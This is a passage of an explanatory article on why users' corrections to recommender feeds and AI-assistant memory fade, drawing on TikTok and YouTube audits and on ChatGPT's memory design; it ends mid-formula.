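# Why user corrections to an AI's inferred preferences fade and how to make them stick

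## What is a correction to an AI's picture of your preferences, and what would it mean for it to last?

Recommender systems choose what appears in a video feed, online shop or music app. Like AI assistants such as ChatGPT, they adapt to each user. Few people fill in a form about their tastes, so the systems mostly infer them from what people watch, buy, skip and type. An inferred preference is a like, dislike or trait that a system attributes to a user who never stated it.

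Many of these inferences are right and useful, but some are wrong from the start. Taylor (2026), in *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory*, reports that Spotify recommends him both Rage Against the Machine and the *K-Pop Demon Hunters* soundtrack, because his six-year-old daughter shares the account. Others draw too broad a conclusion from a small fact. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), the reporter describes once asking for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and the chatbot has since treated the reporter as someone who doesn't care for lentils. Still others were once true but are now out of date.

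A correction is any deliberate act by a user that adds, removes, changes or suppresses an inferred preference. For a long time, most users had no way to make one. *Interacting with Recommenders* (Jugovac and Jannach, 2017) noted that many applications only let people click on a recommendation, even when it was outdated or based on a misreading of their actions. Buttons, sliders and editable profiles are now common, and complaints have shifted to what happens after people use them.

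Two invented but ordinary cases show how a correction can fade. A woman who spent a winter watching cooking videos on TikTok has had enough of them. For several days she presses "Not interested", which is behind a long press or in the Share menu, on every cooking clip. She starts seeing fewer of them and stops pressing, but a few weeks later her feed is full of cooking again. In the second case, a man told his AI assistant two years ago that he was vegetarian. He now eats meat, tells the assistant so, and gets a recipe for roast chicken. Ten days later he opens a new chat, asks for a week of dinners, and gets chickpeas, tofu and mushrooms.

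Both would say the correction didn't last, but the causes may have little in common. Seeing why takes a rough knowledge of how the AI works.

### How a recommender gets from behaviour to a feed

A recommender starts from a log of what its users do. *Control your scroll*, TikTok's one-page guide for users, lists what the app logs: likes, comments, shares, favourites, the accounts someone follows, the topics they searched for, how long they watched a video and whether they finished it. The feed also draws on what other people with similar interests enjoyed.

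Some of these events are explicit signals, actions a user takes to tell the system a preference, such as pressing "Not interested" or editing a profile. Others are implicit signals, behaviour that the system interprets as a preference, such as watch time or skipping. Explicit signals take effort and few people give them, while every swipe produces an implicit one. TikTok relies on implicit signals. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's documentation, which advises people who want a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app".

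The two become harder to tell apart when users learn how the system works. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some deliberately skipped a video fast, hoping to steer what came next, which the paper calls intentional implicit feedback. These users mean the skip as a correction, but the system logs it like any other skip.

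The system computes a profile from the log, a stored description of the user that it uses to choose what to show. The profile is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that places the user in the same space as the items. A simple system estimates how well a user and an item match by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a cooking clip at (0.8, 0.3) give 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, while a chess clip at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.18. Real embeddings are far longer, and no single number in them has to represent cooking, so the user has no cooking entry to delete.

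A profile can also consist of sentences. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, argue for profiles short and clear enough for a person to read and edit. In their illustration, a viewer who disliked *Memento*, *The Hangover* and *Saving Private Ryan* gets a summary that includes "I don't like complicated movies", and deletes that sentence. Other systems rely more directly on the record of what a user did. X published the code of its feed in 2026, and PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that the feed's model ranks posts from the user's history of likes, replies and shares, without hand-built categories. In such a design, the log largely replaces the profile, and there may be little else to correct.

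The remaining steps narrow a huge pool of items to a screenful. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), moderation usually removes forbidden items first, and then a fast, crude filter retrieves candidates that might suit the user. A slower model ranks them, and a final pass compares the top-ranked items with one another, for instance to avoid showing ten clips from one creator. On YouTube, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, billions of videos are narrowed to hundreds or thousands of candidates, and about ten are displayed.

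Ranking is where the predictions turn into an order. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, in which P stands for a probability:

Value = 1 · P(like) + 3 · P(comment) + 10 · P(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − 6 · P(fake account) − 7 · P(low-quality news) − 10 · P(clickbait)

Suppose the model predicts, for a cooking clip, a 0.10 chance of a like, 0.01 of a comment and 0.02 of a share, with an expected dwell time (how long the user lingers) of 0.5 on some fixed scale. With the penalties at zero, the clip scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.20 + 2.00 = 2.33. A travel clip with predictions of 0.20, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2 scores 1.36. The cooking clip ranks higher because the model expects the user to linger on it longer, even though she is twice as likely to like the travel clip.

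The formula has no term for what the user asked for, so a press of "Not interested" has to take effect another way. It can lower the predictions or trigger a rule that removes items. Google gives the removal of items the user explicitly disliked as an example of what the last pass does. A removal rule holds for as long as the platform keeps it, but a lowered prediction can rise again with new evidence.

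### Where an assistant holds facts about a user

Telling an assistant something does not retrain its language model. When the assistant seems to remember, the software around the model has added stored text to the model's input along with the new message. That text can come from three places.

The nearest place a correction can be kept is the current conversation, meaning whatever the user and the assistant have written since the chat began. A correction made there can work at once, as it did when the lapsed vegetarian got his roast chicken. But it carries over to a new chat only if the software has saved it elsewhere or can look it up in the old one.

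Saved memories are separate notes that the assistant keeps about the user, who can see and delete them. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, dates them to April 2024. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Such a note tends to go stale, still listing the trip as upcoming after the user has come home.

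A memory summary is a description of the user that the assistant writes and rewrites from past chats and other sources. In ChatGPT, a background process called "dreaming" writes and updates the summary. It can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without anyone asking. It also picks up things said in passing. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The summary that users see contains only the highlights and may leave out details that the system can still use, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

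The summary draws on old chats and, depending on the user's plan and region, on files and connected apps such as Gmail. So the man in the example may have "vegetarian" in a saved memory, "enjoys plant-based cooking" in a summary and forty tofu recipes in his chat history, while his statement that he eats meat again is one sentence in one conversation.

### What a correction can touch

The narrowest correction applies to one item, such as hiding a video or never showing a jacket again. Users can be disappointed even when the system carries it out fully, because people often reject one item when they mean something broader. Someone who presses "Not interested" on a clip about sourdough might be tired of that clip, its maker, bread, or cooking altogether, and the press alone doesn't show which.

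When a user corrects a topic, the scope of the correction is clear. TikTok's Manage Topics lets a user turn a topic up or down, and TikTok also offers filters for words the user does not want to see. Turning a topic down is a suppression, a correction that tells the system to show or mention something less or not at all. A user can also suppress information in an AI assistant, for example by selecting "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT's memory summary. OpenAI says this reduces later references to the information but leaves its source in place.

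A deeper correction edits the profile, which is the description the system consults. The user might delete the note "is vegetarian" or rewrite a sentence in the summary. Deeper still, the user can correct the history from which the system derived that description. According to Jugovac and Jannach, Amazon let customers indicate that certain items behind its recommendations should no longer count, which is useful after buying a gift for somebody else. The equivalent for an assistant is deleting an old chat. Changing the profile or the history does not automatically change the other. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves every mention in past conversations in place.

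The broadest correction is a reset, such as TikTok's option to refresh the feed, but even a reset may not clear everything. ChatGPT has a command that deletes what the summary shows and turns memory off, but past chats remain, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

### Four tests of a lasting correction

With these parts in view, "lasting" can have a definition. A correction lasts if it passes four tests.

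1. It takes effect. The system shows or says less of the unwanted thing, or more of the wanted one, than it would have done without the correction.
2. It survives new behaviour. The effect holds while the user goes on watching, clicking and chatting as people do, including the odd look at the rejected subject.
3. It survives the next rebuild of the profile. The effect is still there after the platform has recomputed the embedding or the assistant has rewritten its summary.
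4. It covers the same preference in other words. Someone who has withdrawn "vegetarian" should not keep getting menus because another note reads "plant-based" or "avoids meat".

When a correction fails the second or third test, the corrected preference regains roughly its earlier influence on what the system shows or says, which is called reversion. Measuring reversion requires a baseline as well as measurements before and after the correction. Suppose cooking made up 30% of the woman's feed before she pressed the button, and the baseline, its share of a new account's feed, is 4%. A drop to 6% means the correction took effect almost fully, and a climb back to 27% is reversion. If she had asked for no cooking at all, the target would be zero, and 6% would be a partial failure. The standard for a correction about diet is stricter still, because even one menu built on the wrong assumption is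 a mistake, whatever the average.

In practice, a mechanism can do well on one test and be useless on another. A filter on the word "recipe" can keep working however much the user watches and however often the model is retrained, but still let through a clip captioned "what I eat in a day" unless the platform also matches related terms. A sentence in the current chat may cover every phrasing, since the model processes its meaning and not just its exact words, but have no effect tomorrow. Deleting a saved memory can pass the first test for a week, then fail the third when the assistant next writes its summary from the old chats.

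The second test is the contentious one. An override is a correction stored apart from inferences and ranked above them until the user changes it, so it passes by design. A system that treats a correction as one more piece of evidence passes only until enough contrary behaviour outweighs it. Some designers would defend the evidence approach by arguing that people change their minds without saying so.

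### Three things that look alike from outside

When the cooking clips or the chickpeas come back, the user sees only that something she rejected has returned. This can happen in at least three ways.

The correction may never have taken effect. The assistant may have agreed but written nothing down, or written the new fact down but failed to fetch it when it was needed. Some memory systems fetch whichever old records most resemble the current request, and *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test suite for assistants that serve one user over a long period, points out that such a system has no way to demote outdated ones. A request for dinner ideas resembles forty tofu recipes more than it resembles a remark about eating meat again, so the system fetches the recipes. *HorizonBench* (2026), another test suite, criticizes earlier tests with changing information because failing to find a preference and failing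 to update it produced the same error, which made it hard for researchers to tell the two apart.

In the second history, the correction worked and then wore off, though nothing about the user had changed. Either his few presses counted for less as they aged, until the old evidence outweighed them, or a rebuild left them out. In the third, the user's behaviour changed and the system followed it. The man with the chickpeas may have spent the past month asking for meatless recipes because his new partner is vegetarian. If so, the system replaced his correction with a newer inference, as its designers intended, and he may or may not agree with the result.

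The last two are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Kaplan and colleagues test what they call "relapse" on TikTok with sock-puppet accounts, which researchers run with scripted behaviour. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports what appeared after the accounts stopped pressing the button. But the accounts that stop pressing also watch the topic's videos, and none of them just skips the topic. The experiment therefore shows how the feed responds when an account watches these videos without then pressing the button, but it cannot show whether the effect of a press fades by itself.

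Behaviour is also an uncertain guide to whether a preference has changed. Brown borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what a person spontaneously wants and what, on reflection, they want to want. A man who removes sports betting from his feed and then watches three betting clips late at night sends strong implicit signals of interest. He may have changed his mind, or he may have slipped back into the habit he made the correction to escape.

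To tell the three histories apart, someone would need to know whether the effect ever appeared, when it ended, and what the system relied on when it ended. The feed or the reply does not show this. The third item is provenance, the record of which event, chat or user statement a stored preference came from. Suppose the man could open his profile and see the source of the entry "vegetarian". If the only source were a two-year-old chat, he would know that his correction had never reached that entry. If the source were eleven recipe requests from the past month, he would know that the system overrode his correction because of those requests.

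## How well do "Not interested" buttons and topic controls hold on today's platforms?

A user who is tired of cooking videos has more ways to change her feed in late 2026 than she had two years earlier. She can reject a single video, ask for less of the whole topic, filter out a word or reset the feed. The companies promise something different for each control, and often less than its label suggests.

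### What users can change

Rejecting a single post is the most familiar correction, but its scope varies by app. Instagram puts "Not interested" in the three-dot menu on a post. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a description of the feed's software updated in June 2026, pressing it stops the system from showing posts from that author, and the system "will attempt to demote similar content". For the Explore page, Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes only an attempt to filter out similar content. Someone who rejects a sourdough video in the main feed therefore stops seeing that baker's posts, which may be more than they wanted, while other bread videos may still appear.

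YouTube splits those two meanings between two buttons, "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". TikTok has one button and has described it in two ways. In the company's 2023 announcement of its feed refresh, Grover and Wang, who led product teams there, wrote that people could say "not interested" to skip future videos from a particular creator or with a particular sound. A later one-page guide, which the New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe hosts for TikTok, says that TikTok won't recommend similar videos, topics or trends. Someone who had read the guide would therefore expect pressing the button on a cooking video to remove cooking from their feed, not just videos from that creator or with that sound.

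Topic controls remove some of that ambiguity. The most developed is Instagram's Your Algorithm. It launched for Reels in the United States in December 2025, then expanded to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June 2026, where it is available worldwide in English (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025, and later updates). Users see an AI-written summary of their inferred interests and can type in subjects they want more or less of. Changes made in one part of the app apply in the others. Some recommended posts also carry a label such as "From Running", which names the interest behind the recommendation and links to the controls. The label provides a little provenance, but it doesn't show what the user did that led Instagram to infer the interest.

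So far, the control works on little besides topics. Bell (2026), in *You Can Personalize Your Instagram Algorithm Now*, pointed out that users could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in a June 2026 statement reposted by the Civic Tech Field Guide that the company planned to add people, moods and types of content. Facebook has its own Your Algorithm, which lists interests the system infers from each user's activity in the app. Since October 2026, Facebook users have also been able to steer their Feed and Reels with written prompts, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026).

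TikTok's Manage Topics is coarser, with a little over ten categories, such as Travel, Nature and Sports. TikTok warns in *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) that the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". The nearest category to cooking is Food & Drinks, so the woman would turn down restaurant reviews along with recipes. In November 2025 TikTok began testing another setting in the same menu, for AI-generated videos, according to ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content* (2025).

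Google offers similar settings outside YouTube. In Discover, the article feed in its mobile app, people can follow a subject or say they are not interested in it. My Ad Center, which Google launched in 2022, lets them ask for fewer ads on a topic or from a brand. These settings are for ads, so someone who asks for fewer gambling ads should not expect betting videos to disappear from their YouTube recommendations.

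Word filters come closest to an override. TikTok restricts any video containing a keyword the user has listed, and said in June 2025 that people had filtered more than 200 million words. It was then adding an AI version that also catches synonyms and shows users which extra words it is filtering, and planned to double the limit to 200 words per user. Instagram and Facebook have a similar list, Hidden Words. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "meat", "steak" or "carnivore diet" in the caption or hashtags. A steak video with no caption would presumably still appear.

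The remaining controls act on past activity. YouTube users can delete single videos from their watch history, or clear or pause all of it, to remove the evidence behind a recommendation. According to Grover and Wang, TikTok's refresh makes the feed look as if the person had just signed up, and the system then starts learning from new interactions. ChannelX, a trade site for online sellers, adds that a refresh doesn't override settings the user has already chosen, so a keyword filter should still work afterward. It is unclear how thorough the refresh is. An interviewee in a Mozilla Foundation article said that it deletes no data from TikTok's servers and that the old subjects come back after some time, but offered no test of either claim.

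Some corrections expire after a set time. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, a user can post a request that begins "Dear Algo", and Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) says that it adjusts the feed for three days. Meta's option to snooze suggested posts lasts 30 days. On Facebook, a newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. Meta has used temporary adjustments since at least 2022, when Facebook launched "Show more" and "Show less". MediaPost's *New Updates Give Facebook Users More Control Over Their Feed* reported that pressing either button would "temporarily" change the rank of a post and others like it. Those buttons are now called "Interested" and "Not interested", as an update to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*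 (2022) notes. If a time limit still applies, users can't tell from the label "Not interested", which also sounds more absolute than "Show less".

### An audit of TikTok with cloned accounts

All of these descriptions come from the companies. Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University tested what TikTok's button does in practice by running scripted accounts in the mobile app on emulated Android phones. Their results appeared in conference proceedings in May 2026.

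In any such test, two accounts running the same script can receive different videos by chance, so their viewing histories can diverge before a button is pressed on either one. The team got around this problem by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages in which the app reported one account's viewing to TikTok, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them to TikTok's servers. The new account then had the old one's viewing history without having played any videos.

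To check that this worked, they made four clones of an account that had been watching cooking videos. They requested the next 200 videos for each account without sending TikTok any viewing data. The original and its clones received statistically indistinguishable numbers of cooking videos, and all five received far more than three blank accounts did.

Each run of the main experiment had three phases of 200 videos. In phase 1, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping everything else within two seconds. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified videos as on or off topic using the caption, hashtags and creator's profile. It matched the majority judgment of four human raters about 94% to 96% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking figures are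 probably too low.

For phase 2, the researchers made four clones of that account. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested". In phase 3, one account from each pair carried on as before, and the other went back to watching videos on the topic without marking them. The researchers ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each run used six new accounts, two of them for comparison, for a total of 90.

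The feed adapted quickly in phase 1. In the cooking test, 89 of the 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 17 in the feed of an account that skipped everything. There were also 89 betting videos in the betting test and 76 fitness videos in the fitness test, compared with three each in the comparison feeds.

A smaller test, on cooking alone, measured how much rejection reduced those numbers. The researchers made six clones of a cooking account and had two keep watching cooking videos, two skip them and two press "Not interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. Each figure is based on 400 videos across two accounts. Compared with watching, skipping cut cooking's share by 47.5% and the button cut it by 84.4%.

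The 84.4% is more impressive than it looks, because the accounts had watched each video before rejecting it. TikTok repeatedly received signs of both interest and disinterest in the same clip, and the button outweighed the watching. But the remaining 4.75% was not significantly different from the share in an unpersonalized feed. The button had removed roughly as much cooking as the account's history had added, and because cooking is a popular subject, about one clip in 21 was still about it.

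Results from the fifteen full runs were less consistent. Both methods generally reduced how much of the topic appeared, but the button did significantly better than skipping in only ten of the fifteen. The topic's return in phase 3 depended on both the subject and the method.

| Topic | Share of feed in phase 1, watching (comparison account) | Runs in which the button beat skipping, phase 2 | Runs in which the topic returned after skipping, phase 3 | Runs in which the topic returned after "Not interested", phase 3 |
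|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% (8.5%) | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% (1.5%) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% (1.5%) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues say a topic has returned, or "relapsed", if the account that went back to watching it received significantly more of it, at the 99% confidence level, than the twin account that kept rejecting it. If the twin saw 10 videos on the topic out of 200, the other account would need to see at least 25 out of 200 for the run to count as a relapse. A relapse can therefore be much smaller than a reversion, and the topic may have returned slightly even in a run without a relapse.

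Across all topics, the subject returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested". The deliberate correction did better, as one would hope, but the sample is small. If the thirty outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time.

The gap may also reflect how many videos on the topic the feed still offered, rather than a lasting effect of the button. If the button left fewer cooking clips in the feed than skipping did, the account that used it had fewer chances in phase 3 to show renewed interest by watching one. The researchers kept phase 2 to 200 videos partly because too much negative feedback might have left nothing on the topic to watch afterwards. Scarcity might also help explain why betting returned least often, since betting videos are rare on TikTok to begin with and the company restricts gambling content.

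### Watching undid the correction

Every account that stopped rejecting a topic in phase 3 was also watching it, so TikTok had fresh evidence of interest, and the only evidence against it was earlier presses or skips. The audit therefore shows that later behaviour can override a correction on TikTok, and that it does so more often when the correction consisted of skipping. (The next section explains why recommenders give behaviour that much power.) The audit did not test whether a correction also wears off with time alone. That would have required an account that pressed "Not interested" for 200 videos and then stopped pressing but kept skipping the topic, or one that stayed idle for a month before the researchers checked its feed again.

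Some press coverage missed this distinction. Shopifreaks' *TikTok’s ‘not interested’ feedback cuts unwanted videos 84% but only briefly* (2026) reported that the effect "fades quickly" unless users keep repeating the signal, and wrongly credited the study to Northwestern University. It also reported that even brief re-engagement resets the feed. In phase 3, however, the accounts watched every video on the topic over a stretch of 200 videos, and ten of the fifteen runs with the button still showed no relapse.

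According to the paper's abstract, a topic dominates many accounts' feeds again "once accounts cease to indicate disinterest". Readers could easily make the first mistake here, because the abstract doesn't mention that these accounts also watched content on the topic. The introduction is clearer and describes a user who "re-engages" with the content.

If "Not interested" presses expired, the woman with the cooking videos would have to renew them for as long as she used the app. If watching undoes them, she can keep cooking videos away by scrolling past them, at least as far as this evidence goes. That may still be hard. Most people who are trying to give something up lapse occasionally, and none of the experiment's scripted accounts did so by watching, for example, one recipe in ten.

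Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts also differed from real users in other ways. The accounts never liked, shared, commented or followed anyone. They cared about one topic, rejected it more persistently than most people would, and took up no new interests. A real person who loses interest in cooking may start watching videos about trains, which would compete with cooking videos for space in the feed. The audit also covered TikTok at only one point in time, and it tested only the button and skipping, so it provides no evidence on how well Manage Topics, the keyword filters or the refresh hold up.

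### Two studies of YouTube, 11% and 88%

Researchers had already tested YouTube's buttons in similar ways, and the two best-known studies seem to contradict each other. Both are a few years old, so they are better evidence about how to measure a correction than about how YouTube's buttons work in late 2026.

For Mozilla's 2022 study *Does This Button Work?*, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or the removal of a video from the watch history. For a control group, it sent nothing. The volunteers contributed records of more than 567 million recommended videos. Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos to judge whether a later recommendation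 resembled a rejected one, and the team trained a model on their judgements to cover the rest.

Compared with the control group, whose button did nothing, "Not interested" prevented 11% of recommendations similar to videos the volunteers had rejected, and a dislike prevented 12%. Removing a video from the history prevented 29%, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

Liu, Wu and Resnick reported a very different figure in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). Like the later TikTok audit, their study used sock-puppet accounts. They had each account watch many videos on an assigned topic (the "stain phase"), then repeat a single method for getting rid of that topic (the "scrub phase"). "Not interested" worked best, significantly reducing home-page recommendations for every topic they tested and removing 88% of them on average.

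The kinds of accounts used explain a good part of the difference. A scripted account has one recent interest, which the script rejects repeatedly. Mozilla's volunteers used their own accounts, often with years of history, and pressed the button when they felt like it. Between presses they kept using YouTube and could still watch videos like the ones they had rejected. A single press should have less effect on a long history than repeated presses have on a short one.

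The two teams also measured different things. Mozilla checked whether later recommendations resembled the specific video a user had rejected. Liu, Wu and Resnick measured how much of the home page a topic took up. They also found that neither staining nor scrubbing had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video, so the same button will look less effective in a study that includes those recommendations.

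This may also be why the two studies differ on which button works best. Videos that closely resemble a rejected one often come from the same channel, so blocking that channel removes many of them. But a topic is spread across many channels. If fifty channels supply a person's cooking videos, blocking one leaves forty-nine, while "Not interested" could lead the system to lower its estimate of the person's interest in all fifty.

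YouTube objected to Mozilla's report, saying its controls are not meant to filter out entire topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers. This is a fair account of the design, and in giving it YouTube concedes part of Mozilla's case. People who press "Not interested" to get rid of a subject want something that, by YouTube's own description, the button doesn't offer.

The 88% is close to what TikTok's button achieved under similar conditions, which suggests that both systems can respond strongly to a clear, repeated signal. The 11% is a better guide to what an ordinary user got from YouTube in 2022. Liu, Wu and Resnick ended their experiment with the scrub phase, so the 88% measures whether a correction takes effect but not how long it lasts.

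### Who knows about the button, and what they mean by it

Many users never correct their recommendations with "Not interested". Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, and 44% did not know the button existed. Of those who did, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is fewer than half of all respondents. Those who knew about the button rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, a lukewarm score but much higher than some online discussions would suggest.

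Mozilla's respondents were less satisfied. About 39% of the 2,757 people who answered its survey said YouTube's controls had made no difference to their recommendations. All the respondents had chosen to install an extension for investigating YouTube, so they were probably already more critical than most users.

The survey covered YouTube, and the share of TikTok users who know about TikTok's button may be quite different. Kaplan and colleagues call the button's placement unintuitive and say some users may not know it exists. Shopifreaks reported that the button "appears deliberately hidden", but the paper does not allege that TikTok hid it on purpose. Kaplan and colleagues also conclude from earlier research on feeds and advertising that people rarely adopt such controls, because the controls are hard to use or don't work well.

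It is harder to tell what people mean by pressing a button than whether they pressed it. Meta gave an example in 2022, when it explained the model behind "Show more" and "Show less". Some users like a post and then tell Facebook that they want to see less of the same. These signals are compatible, because someone can like a friend's holiday photo and use "Show less" to avoid seeing forty more. A system that simply added the signals up might wrongly classify that person as indifferent.

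Some users press the button to avoid content that could harm them. Kaplan and colleagues cite interview studies in which TikTok users complained that the button failed to stop potentially damaging content, and a study of people with histories of disordered eating who kept seeing weight-loss advertisements. For such a person, an 84% reduction may not be enough, since the few videos that remain are the ones that do the harm. The researchers similarly say of their own result that the button can have a statistically significant effect and still fall short of what users expect.

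The button collects none of this, so the company has to guess. Meta makes some of its guesses before anyone has pressed anything. To rank Instagram's recommendations, it predicts, among other things, how likely the user is to choose "Interested" if the app puts the question below a Reel. The signals Meta lists for that prediction are mostly behaviour, including what the user has reshared, which parts of Instagram they have just visited, and how often other viewers went on to the author's profile.

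## Why do recommenders relearn a preference the user has rejected?

The audit by Kaplan and colleagues showed that watching a topic again can undo an earlier "Not interested" on TikTok. A rejected preference can also return when the user has done nothing to prompt this. The causes differ in how fast they work and in what would stop them. The simplest cause is that one correction has little weight compared with a long record of behaviour.

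### One press against eighty watched videos

Suppose a platform estimates a user's interest in a topic as the share of videos shown on that topic that the user watches. It has shown the woman from the earlier example 100 cooking videos, and she watched 80 of them, so the estimate is 0.80. She presses "Not interested", which the platform counts as ten skips. The estimate drops only to 80/110, or about 0.73. To bring it down to 0.10, she would have to press the button 70 times.

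The same press has more effect on a new account. If she had watched 8 of 10 cooking videos, the press would halve the estimate from 0.80 to 0.40, but if she had watched 800 of 1,000, the estimate would fall only to 0.79. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two YouTube studies.

The figure of ten skips is invented, and real recommenders use far more complicated models, but the imbalance is real. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, describe the usual training, in which clicked items serve as positive examples and the system learns to predict what else the user would click. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, a paper written mostly by Google engineers, point out that the training objective often ignores negative feedback.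 In such a system, a press has no effect on recommendations unless some other component acts on it.

Some recommenders give recent behaviour more weight, which helps them drop outdated interests but also makes corrections expire. A typical user of the Chinese video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gets about 400 videos a day. If a recommender there considered only the last 1,000 videos, a correction would stop counting after about two and a half days.

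### Edits that disappear when the profile is rebuilt

A correction can also disappear without any new activity by the user. Suppose the woman sets cooking to zero on a settings page, and the platform saves that zero in her profile. Her log still contains 80 cooking videos out of 100 watched. The next time the platform computes her profile from the log, the estimate returns to 0.80.

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) describe recommenders that repeatedly make recommendations, collect responses and retrain. They say the most common approach is to retrain on the data from every round so far.

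When the profile is an embedding, a rebuild can also make a saved correction hard to carry over. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes two ways to update such a model. The first is to refit it from scratch on the old and new data together. This may change what the individual numbers mean, so a platform that had saved a user's change to the seventeenth number couldn't simply copy it into the new profile. The second is to keep some of the numbers fixed, such as those describing the items, and update the rest. This preserves the numbers' meaning, but the fitting may no longer be theoretically guaranteed to settle on an answer.

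Neither paper studies user edits, but the procedure implies that a rebuild would erase them. In principle, a platform can easily prevent this. It can log the correction as a separate event, or store it elsewhere and reapply it after every rebuild, as an override does. It can also delete the evidence for the rejected preference. This may partly explain why, in Mozilla's study, removing a video from the YouTube watch history prevented more unwanted recommendations than pressing "Not interested". AI assistants that rewrite their summaries from old chats have the same problem, which a later section covers.

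### Deleting a label leaves the numbers in place

In the two-number example from the first section, the user's embedding was (0.9, 0.1), and a cooking clip at (0.8, 0.3) scored 0.75. Suppose she deletes "Cooking" from a list of interests, but the ranking model uses only the embedding. The clip still scores 0.75, and a restaurant tour at (0.7, 0.2) still scores 0.65.

A more responsive platform might move her embedding away from the cooking clip she rejected, for instance by subtracting half of the clip's numbers. Her embedding is then (0.5, −0.05), and the cooking clip's score falls to 0.385. The score of a gardening clip at (0.7, 0.6) also falls, from 0.69 to 0.32, because the two clips have similar embeddings. She likes gardening and watches the next such clip to the end, so the platform adds half of that clip's numbers to her embedding, making it (0.85, 0.25). The cooking clip now scores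 0.755, slightly more than before she rejected it, although she hasn't watched any cooking since.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, saw something similar in a simulation with 100,000 items. Some of the items represented problematic content, and the simulated users leaned towards it from the start. Even when the researchers reduced the problematic items from 1% of the total to 0.1%, the recommender showed more and more of them as the users interacted. Ordinary items that matched the users' initial tastes served as a "bridge" to the problematic ones.

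Luo and colleagues report field data on how a change in one subject spreads to others. For about a week in spring 2022, a Chinese platform tried to reduce late-night use by promoting short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, each of whom received at most one boosted video. Their late-night use instead rose by 14.75% compared with the control group.

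The feeds also changed in subjects that the platform hadn't promoted. Gaming videos rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of recommendations during the campaign, a relative increase of 3.85%, and the increase remained about the same size over the next eight weeks. The shares of anime and sports also rose, while those of books and cars fell. The subjects that had appeared most often alongside celebrity content in users' earlier feeds tended to gain the most.

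These shifts are small. Luo and colleagues also couldn't observe the recommender updating its picture of users, so they inferred the update from the changed feeds. Still, the simplest reading is that evidence about one subject altered the system's estimates for related subjects, and that the changes outlasted the campaign by weeks. The experiment pushed people towards a subject, not away from one, so it can't show how often evidence about related subjects brings back a rejected one.

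### The loop between showing and watching

The most persistent cause is a feedback loop. The user can watch only what the platform shows her, and what she watches determines what it shows next. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the consequences, though no platform uses exactly this formula.

Let p be the platform's estimate of the woman's interest in cooking, measured this time as the fraction of her whole feed that consists of cooking videos she watches. Cooking's share of the feed is s, and p′ is the estimate after the next update:

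s = b + k · p

p′ = (1 − a) · p + a · q · s

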